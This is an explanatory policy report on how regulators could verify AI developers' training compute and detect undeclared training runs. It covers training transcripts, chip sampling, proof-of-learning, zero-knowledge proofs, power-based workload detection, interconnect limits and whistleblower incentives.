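Inventing a false training transcript should be very hard because the model's weights could have taken so many other values. Large models are spread across many chips, so each hash covers only a slice of the model, but even a slice usually contains millions of weights. Shavit considers it plausible that nobody could forge a transcript at reasonable cost, but does not prove it. Inspectors would have an advantage because they could keep some of their tests secret until the developer had committed to its transcript.

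The scheme also needs chips with suitable security features. When Shavit wrote in 2023, chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without these features. The same chips can also run climate models and other scientific software. Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish such work from AI training on the chip itself, so some chips would have to stay outside the scheme.

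### How many chips to inspect

If 1% of a developer's chips carry a trace of a run, the chance that 300 chips chosen at random all carry none is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Checking 300 chips therefore finds at least one trace about 95% of the time, and checking 460 raises that to 99%. These odds depend on the share of chips with a trace and hardly at all on how many chips the developer owns.

That share depends on how many chips took part in the run and how often they save fingerprints. Shavit suggests an average of one every ten days. At that rate, a chip that worked throughout the missing 40 days would have about a 98% chance of saving at least one (1 − e^−4). If the invented developer owned 200,000 chips, 10% of them would have taken part, and about 9.8% would hold a fingerprint from those days. An inspector would need to check about 30 chips for a 95% chance of finding such a fingerprint.

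Catching a smaller run takes more inspections because it leaves traces on fewer chips. Shavit calculates that if an owner has 100,000 chips comparable to NVIDIA's H100, an inspector would have to check 60 of them each year to have a 90% chance of catching a prohibited run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP, the inspector would have to check 771.

These figures apply only to runs that reach twice the legal threshold. A fingerprint saved before a run crosses the threshold could also come from a run that stopped below it, so the inspector needs one from well after the crossing. A detailed log makes the task easier. Any fingerprint from the missing 40 days would contradict the invented developer's log, even one the chip saved before the run crossed 10^26.

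### Repeating part of the run

The last step of Shavit's scheme comes from "proof-of-learning", which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer keeps a training transcript. A checker confirms that the starting weights look random, then chooses several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the checker loads the first checkpoint, repeats the recorded training steps and measures how far the result is from the second. A small difference is acceptable because training is never perfectly repeatable on ordinary systems.

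Repeating the whole hypothetical run would cost as much as the original, so an inspector would have to choose from its 360 six-hour segments. Repeating 20 segments would cost about $4.8 million, roughly 6% of the cost of renting the chips for the declared 90 days. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the segments, a random sample of 20 would include at least one falsified segment about 88% of the time.

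But the false log might contain only one false segment. If the developer cut 40 days out of the transcript, the checkpoints on either side of the cut would appear to be six hours apart. Repeating that segment would expose the gap, but a random sample of 20 segments would include it less than 6% of the time. The inspector should first measure how far the weights move between all neighbouring checkpoints, which requires no training, and repeat any segment with an unusually large jump. The inspector should still choose some segments at random, because the developer might otherwise predict which ones will be repeated.

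In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check on training data that requires no retraining. Language models briefly perform better on examples they have just been trained on than on older ones, so an inspector can run a checkpoint on the data that the transcript lists just before it and see whether the model does unusually well. The main weakness is that finding the declared data does not rule out additional data. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared this method with their own and found that the earlier method could not reliably detect added data. This is a serious limitation for checking compute, because a developer that understates its total may well have trained on more data than it declared.

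Researchers have since defeated some of these checks, including the original version of proof-of-learning. A regulator should not rely on one of them alone.

### Small numerical differences between chips

An inspector who repeats a segment may also fail to match its results exactly, even if the developer is honest. Chips round their results after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the rounding differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

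One solution is to measure how much honest runs differ and reject any larger difference. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *OVIG* for companies that pay someone else to train an existing model further. Their method compares gradients, which show how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. They set the tolerance by repeating honest training on ten types of chip from NVIDIA and AMD. The largest language model they tested had 4 billion parameters. The method caught every common shortcut they tried, such as skipping some of the data, and added 14.3% to the total computation.

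In the main tests, the check wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. At that rate, an honest developer facing 20 independent checks would fail at least one about 8% of the time. Chips also make occasional errors that nobody notices. A single failure should therefore lead to another check before any penalty.

The other solution is to make the results identical. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 1.61 billion parameters trained with software that fixes the order of additions and other details of the arithmetic. Anyone can repeat a training step on an NVIDIA chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get the same bits. The team published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so that many volunteers can each check a small part of the run. A commercial developer would not publish all that, but it could use the same kind of arithmetic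 and let an inspector repeat segments on a trusted computer.

Forcing identical results usually slows training. *DASH* (2026) reports that it can slow the backward pass through attention, the mechanism that compares tokens with one another, by up to 37.9%, and offers a way of scheduling that pass that makes it up to 1.28 times faster. The slowdown for training as a whole is smaller. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) puts it at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, but warns of 64% to 89% losses in communication speed when several chips share the work of a single layer, as they often do for very large models.

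At least one leading developer seems to have accepted the drawbacks of deterministic training. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training system for its V4 model deterministic from end to end, so the same machines give the same result each time. A different type of chip might still give a different result, so an inspector might need the same hardware as the developer.

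Liu and Sharma avoid that problem by checking the training while it happens. Their system records a small summary of the weights at every update and repeats a random 1% of updates on the developer's own machines. On a model of 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. By the same arithmetic as for sampling chips, repeating 1% of updates would catch at least one of 300 false updates about 95% of the time, and the summaries should catch many other false updates.

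However, the system relies on a concealed program that runs on the developer's machines and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or alter that program. That assumption may be good enough for academic competitions, one of the uses they have in mind, but a regulator would need stronger protection against a company with skilled engineers and a lot of money at stake.

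### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. The developer first commits to its data and weights, much as it would with a hash, and then produces a proof that an inspector's computer can check in seconds. The inspector would not have to repeat the training or see the model.

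Producing the proof is difficult because it takes a lot of computation and memory. Chips train models with rounded numbers, whereas most proof systems need exact arithmetic on whole numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. In an example from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters uses 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The proof fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

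Proofs of training have still improved considerably. *zkDL* (2023), presented as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, handled models with tens of millions of parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, a system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reached 13 billion parameters, but only for a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Proving one step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, depending on the model, and checking the proof took less than four seconds. Xia and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

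Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving a whole pre-training run this way would take about 500,000 times as much work as the training itself. For the invented run, that would cost roughly $43 trillion.

One proposal is to prove only randomly chosen parts of the training run. Before training, the developer would commit to its model design, data and starting weights, and declare a maximum number of FLOP. During the run, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, and devices on the network would independently record hashes of the traffic between servers. An inspector would then choose steps and individual numbers for the developer to prove. Each step's proof would include a running total of the compute used, and no valid proof could exist for a step that took the total above the declared maximum.

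This proposal best fits a compute threshold, and random sampling makes it far cheaper. If a developer had falsified 1% of the numbers in a result, a random check of 4,605 of them would have only about a 10^-20 chance of missing every false one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away.

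Those estimates depend on solving several open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, mixtures of experts or training across several data centres. According to the proposal, nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward half of a training step, for a model with even a million parameters. This presumably refers to proofs of the chips' real arithmetic, since earlier systems have produced proofs for larger models using simplified numbers. A fundamental obstacle to such proofs would force a redesign.

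A different kind of proof could help with exemptions for harmless models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model performs, but not how the developer trained it or how much compute the training used. The developer commits to the weights before the inspector chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot adapt the model to the test. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion parameters. The method could support a claim that a model scores poorly on dangerous tasks, but the inspector would still have to choose good tests and consider what capabilities further training might add.

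| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | 14.3% more computation | Sampled stretches of further training |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion | Slower arithmetic | Any training step, exactly |
| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A random 1% of updates, plus summaries of all |
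| *VeriLoRA* | 13 billion, mostly fixed | About 1,000 times the training step | One fine-tuning step |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | The finished model's test performance |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | None; costs estimated for 405 billion | An estimated 2% to 10% of training cost | Sampled steps and a limit on total compute |

The hypothetical model has 500 billion parameters, almost 40 times as many as the largest model in these tests, so repeating segments on a trusted computer looks like the better choice for now. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly proposes examining randomly chosen records on isolated computers as its main plan, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

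### What a passed check establishes

An inspector can be fairly confident that the declared run took place as described if the records agree, the sampled chips hold no unexplained fingerprints, and the repeated segments match. The inspector can then reliably calculate the compute used in that run from the number of training steps, the amount of data, and the size of the model. The inspector could still miss a violation, because a sample with a 95% chance of finding a trace fails to find it one time in 20. A second independent sample would reduce the chance of missing it to about one in 400.

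Repeating a segment shows that the model trained on certain text, but not how much compute the developer used to generate that text or how much other generated text it discarded. The invented developer's 3 × 10^25 FLOP of synthetic data generation would need a separate check. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a possible method. Given the hardware, the software and the number of requests the chip handled at once, Cankaya's program used an ordinary processor to reproduce, bit for bit, calculations that a model had run on several types of NVIDIA chip. An inspector could use a similar program to confirm that a particular model had written a sample of the synthetic text. The developer would still have to account for the text it discarded.

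A verified total also leaves open whether the model is harmless, so a developer making that claim would still need to test it.

These checks cover only the runs and chips the inspector knows about. A developer could pass every check on one accurately declared run while training a larger model on chips missing from the inspector's list.

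## Checking that no undeclared training run took place

To rule out an undeclared training run, an inspector has to account for the developer's chips as well as its models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide this task into two checks: that operators of known data centres have declared every large computing job, and that nobody has a large data centre or collection of chips that inspectors don't know about.

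### How large a run the gap could hold

Compute accounting covers known data centres. The inspector adds up the computing used by declared work, subtracts it from the data centre's capacity, and estimates how large a training run the remainder could support. The inspector does not have to identify every job, as long as the unexplained ones are too small in total to matter.

The following example is this report's own calculation. A data centre with 100,000 chips of the type used in the earlier worked run supplies 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. At 40% utilisation, each chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, so the data centre could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP over the 90 days.

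| Share of chip-hours left unexplained | Largest hidden run in 90 days | Largest hidden run in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 3% | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1% | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

If the inspector can explain 90% of the chip-hours, the unexplained 10% could supply about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is too little for a run of 10^26 FLOP but enough for one of 10^25. To rule out the smaller run, the inspector would have to explain about 97% of the chip-hours. Over a year, the same 10% could supply about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold of 10^26. A developer can pause a run and resume it months later from a checkpoint, so the inspector has to add up the unexplained chip-hours across periods.

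The answer also depends on how efficiently the hidden run used the chips. If it used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, it could have performed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days within the 10% gap.

### Converting declared work into chip-hours

A developer declares models and operations, but the data centre's capacity is in chip-hours. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare them.

The inspector can assume that the developer worked efficiently. The pre-training run in the invented example took 43.2 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the inspector believes that 50% was achievable, the run accounts for only 34.6 million chip-hours. The other 8.6 million could have been used for a hidden run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An honest developer with mediocre software would therefore fail the check. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers improve their efficiency.

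The inspector can instead estimate the number of operations from physical measurements, such as power use, and compare it with the declared number. Recomputation complicates this comparison. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer that declares 10^25 FLOP, while its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeated some calculations to save memory. A dishonest developer could give the same explanation for hidden work. The inspector could cap the amount of recomputation allowed, but a strict cap would make honest training less efficient.

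Power is also a poor measure of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy an NVIDIA A100 chip used per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the number format. An inspector with little more than a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's peak capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The strictest additional checks, which included repeating the declared work, reduced the figure to 0.059.

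If that lower figure also held for the example data centre, whose peak capacity over 90 days is 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a hidden run could reach 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspector could then rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP in that period but not one of 10^25 FLOP.

The third method checks whether each job's pattern of power use or data traffic matches what the declared work should produce. It needs a reliable way to recognise different kinds of work.

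### Cloud providers' usage records

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider has its own count of the chip-hours. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that providers keep records and verify customers' activities for regulators, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. Heim and colleagues think the billing and usage data that providers already collect are probably enough to estimate a customer's compute and to distinguish large-scale training from other work. Checking what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, would require access to the customer's code and data.

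Billing records are particularly useful for compute accounting because they show how much capacity the developer bought. Suppose a developer's declared work accounts for 60 million chip-hours, but its invoices add up to 90 million. The unexplained 30 million could have been used for a training run of about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator would know that before looking at any code.

Usage records from computing providers are weakest as evidence about the largest developers, because many of these developers own data centres or have close ties to a company that does. Heim and colleagues would treat a company that supplies its own computing power as a provider, with the same duties. That would close the legal loophole, but the records would then come from the company under inspection. The regulator would need to check them against another source, such as chip sales or sensors the company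 doesn't control.

### Measurements signed by the chips

Chips could also produce verifiable reports of the compute used in training, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes. A chip would sign each report with a secret key, so a regulator could detect any later change.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which secure processors beside the chips could combine many such reports into one statement, for example that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP. Another possible statement is that no model above a threshold had ever been trained on a particular set of chips. This second statement is almost exactly what a regulator needs from a developer that claims to be below the threshold, and it would not reveal the developer's actual total. But it would not cover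 the developer's other chips.

These statements are only as trustworthy as the hardware, which sits in the developer's building. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security features made by Intel and AMD. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and replacing the chips in the example data centre at the same price would cost $3 billion.

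Adding a secure processor to existing chips would be cheaper than replacing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that companies could design and test one version in less than two years. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the necessary protections, tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's counters, did not yet exist.

### Telling training from other work

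An inspector could leave many jobs unidentified if someone could show that they were not training. Researchers call this workload classification, and it improved considerably in 2026.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) describe a program that distinguishes training from other work using nine of the readings that NVIDIA chips already report. It was 98.2% accurate across nine types of chip, but between 43% and 87% accurate on the hardest cases, some of which the researchers had disguised. The method assumes that the operator cannot falsify the readings.

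In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that assumption by measuring an NVIDIA H200's power draw with an external probe. They distinguished between training, ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The moment when training updates the model's weights was especially easy to recognise.

These error rates, though low for a laboratory test, are high for compute accounting. Rahman and Tajdari's program misclassified about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, if the example data centre did no training, 6.6 million chip-hours would still be classified as training, enough for a run of 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. These false alarms alone would make up nearly all the unaccounted-for compute that an inspector could accept when ruling out a run of 10^25 FLOP.

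*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach, which records what declared work looks like and flags anything else. On one H200, the system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 25 million false alarms in 90 days. An inspector would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause.

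The recording is a weak point. If it leaves out some of the declared work, the system may raise constant alarms, so the inspector will notice the mistake. But if the operator trains a model while the inspector is making the recording, the system can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. The inspector therefore needs to know what the chips are running during the recording. Running a known training job afterwards is a useful test, though Kimpson found it does not expose every corrupted recording.

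A power meter for a whole building would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results, usually about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls regularly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

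The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. If the same penalty applied to large models, a hidden run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP would produce a model only as good as one trained without the disguise on about 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger it.

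### Limits on connections between chips

A regulator could also make a large undeclared run impractical by restricting how chips communicate. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights. When a model answers questions, much smaller groups of chips can work separately and send out only text.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data centre's chips into pods of about 128. Chips within a pod would have fast connections, but the links between pods would be fast enough only for traffic such as text, and too slow for ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors could check the wiring and install cameras to detect later changes, without seeing any code. The slow links could also prevent legitimate work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

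The right pod size depends on the legal threshold. On the example's chips, a pod of 128 would need more than six years to perform 10^25 FLOP, while a pod of 1,152 would need about eight months. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), electrical connections limit the most tightly linked groups to about 72 to 144 chips, but optical ones could support more than 1,152. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to ask for larger pods. A limit of 1,152 would still be useful for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which one such pod would take about seven years to reach. Faster chips would shorten all of these times.

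New training methods are a more serious problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites Google DeepMind research in which distributed training achieved comparable performance with about a hundredth of the usual communication. If that works for the largest models, a developer could train one across many pods, and a regulator would have to tighten the limits until they interfered with more of the ordinary work.

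The four sources of evidence are at quite different stages. The development times in the last three rows are estimates from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

| Evidence | Development time | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage records | Providers already hold the basic data | A legal duty to report it |
| Measurements from secure processors | 2 to 5 years | New hardware beside the chips |
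| Comparison with recordings of known work | Under 2 years | Sensors and temporary access to code |
| Connection limits | Under 1 year | Changes to network equipment, cameras and inspections |

The estimate for recordings looks optimistic. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tried this check with sensors outside the chip, and the 2026 test covered a single chip running a model with 168 million parameters.

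### Runs spread over several sites or owners

A developer could also split a run among several cloud providers, each of which would see only a small part of it. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier work arguing that regulators could detect this if each provider can reliably recognise training on its own chips. The regulator would also have to combine the providers' reports and know which accounts belong to the same customer.

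Small gaps at several sites can add up in the same way. If a company has four data centres like the one in the example, and 10% of the chip-hours at each are unexplained, together they could be enough for a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The inspector should therefore add up the gaps for the whole company. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin for the same reason, such as checking each part against half the overall limit.

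None of this helps with a data centre that the regulator does not know about. Satellite images may reveal a large building, but they are unlikely to show whether it contains AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips instead, because only a few companies make them. Inspectors could then check whether a random sample of chips is still where the owners say it is. Chips sold before the tracking began would be harder to trace.

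### Reinforcement learning that looks like ordinary use

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because the model spends much of the training time writing answers, which puts about the same load on a chip as answering customers. A program that labeled this writing "ordinary use" would describe the chips' activity correctly but leave out compute that counts under both the EU guidelines and SB 53.

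Updates to the model's weights would still look like training, but they may be a small share of the work and run on different chips. Connection limits would also be less of an obstacle than in pre-training because the answers are only text, although every pod would need updated copies of the model.

The inspector therefore has to find out how the models' answers were used. Traffic and revenue can support a claim that the chips were serving customers, but a developer's employees may also use its models heavily, and that use brings in no revenue. The developer would need internal usage records to show that the answers were not used for training.

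### Privacy, control and cost

Cloud customers have good reason to object if their provider examines their work for the government. They may be handling medical records or trade secrets, and most will never train a large model. Heim and colleagues would limit the scheme to customers using very large amounts of compute. They also warn that oversight in one country could drive customers to another, so other countries would have to adopt similar rules.

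Privacy-preserving reports address much of this objection. Rahman and Tajdari's readings contain no code, training data or model weights, and a signed statement that a total is below the threshold reveals even less. But some physical measurements can reveal sensitive information. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. A slow meter for a whole building should reveal far less than a fast probe on each chip, so a regulator should use the coarsest measurement that can settle the question.

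Chips that can report on their use could also be built to refuse certain work. A government could abuse that power against companies it disliked, and a hacker might be able to disable a whole data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes letting the chips' rules require several parties to agree to any change. A simpler safeguard for compute accounting would be hardware that can only report, since the inspector needs only measurements.

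The cost depends on how small a gap the regulator wants. Baker and colleagues say that precise accounting might require a sensor for every chip, or millions of devices worldwide. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less accurate. At 72 chips per rack, the example data centre would need about 1,400 sensors instead of 100,000.

The burden is lowest for small developers, which are also the most likely to be below a threshold. A company with 2,000 of the example's chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If it had no other chips, counting them would be enough to show that it had not trained a model above the American threshold that year. To rule out a run above the European one, it would have to account for only about 60% of its chip-hours. Only companies with very large numbers of chips need near-complete accounts, and most of those will already have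 at least one model above the threshold.

### Employees as a source of evidence

Whistleblowers can reveal an undeclared run without any new hardware. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. An employee might also know about unrecorded chips that sensors in known buildings could not detect.

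If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a hidden run, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94%. If only 20 people knew, it would fall to 18%. Real chances are not independent, because a company could choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little. The number of people involved may also fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

A regulator can improve these odds. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings with all relevant employees, so that nobody attracts attention by attending. The regulator could show each employee the parts of the company's declaration that concern their own work. An engineer who looks after 30,000 chips would notice if the declaration listed 20,000, even without knowing what the extra chips were doing.

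Financial rewards may also encourage employees to report undeclared training runs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. A similar program for AI training would also need stronger legal protection than SB 53 gives the engineers who run the chips.
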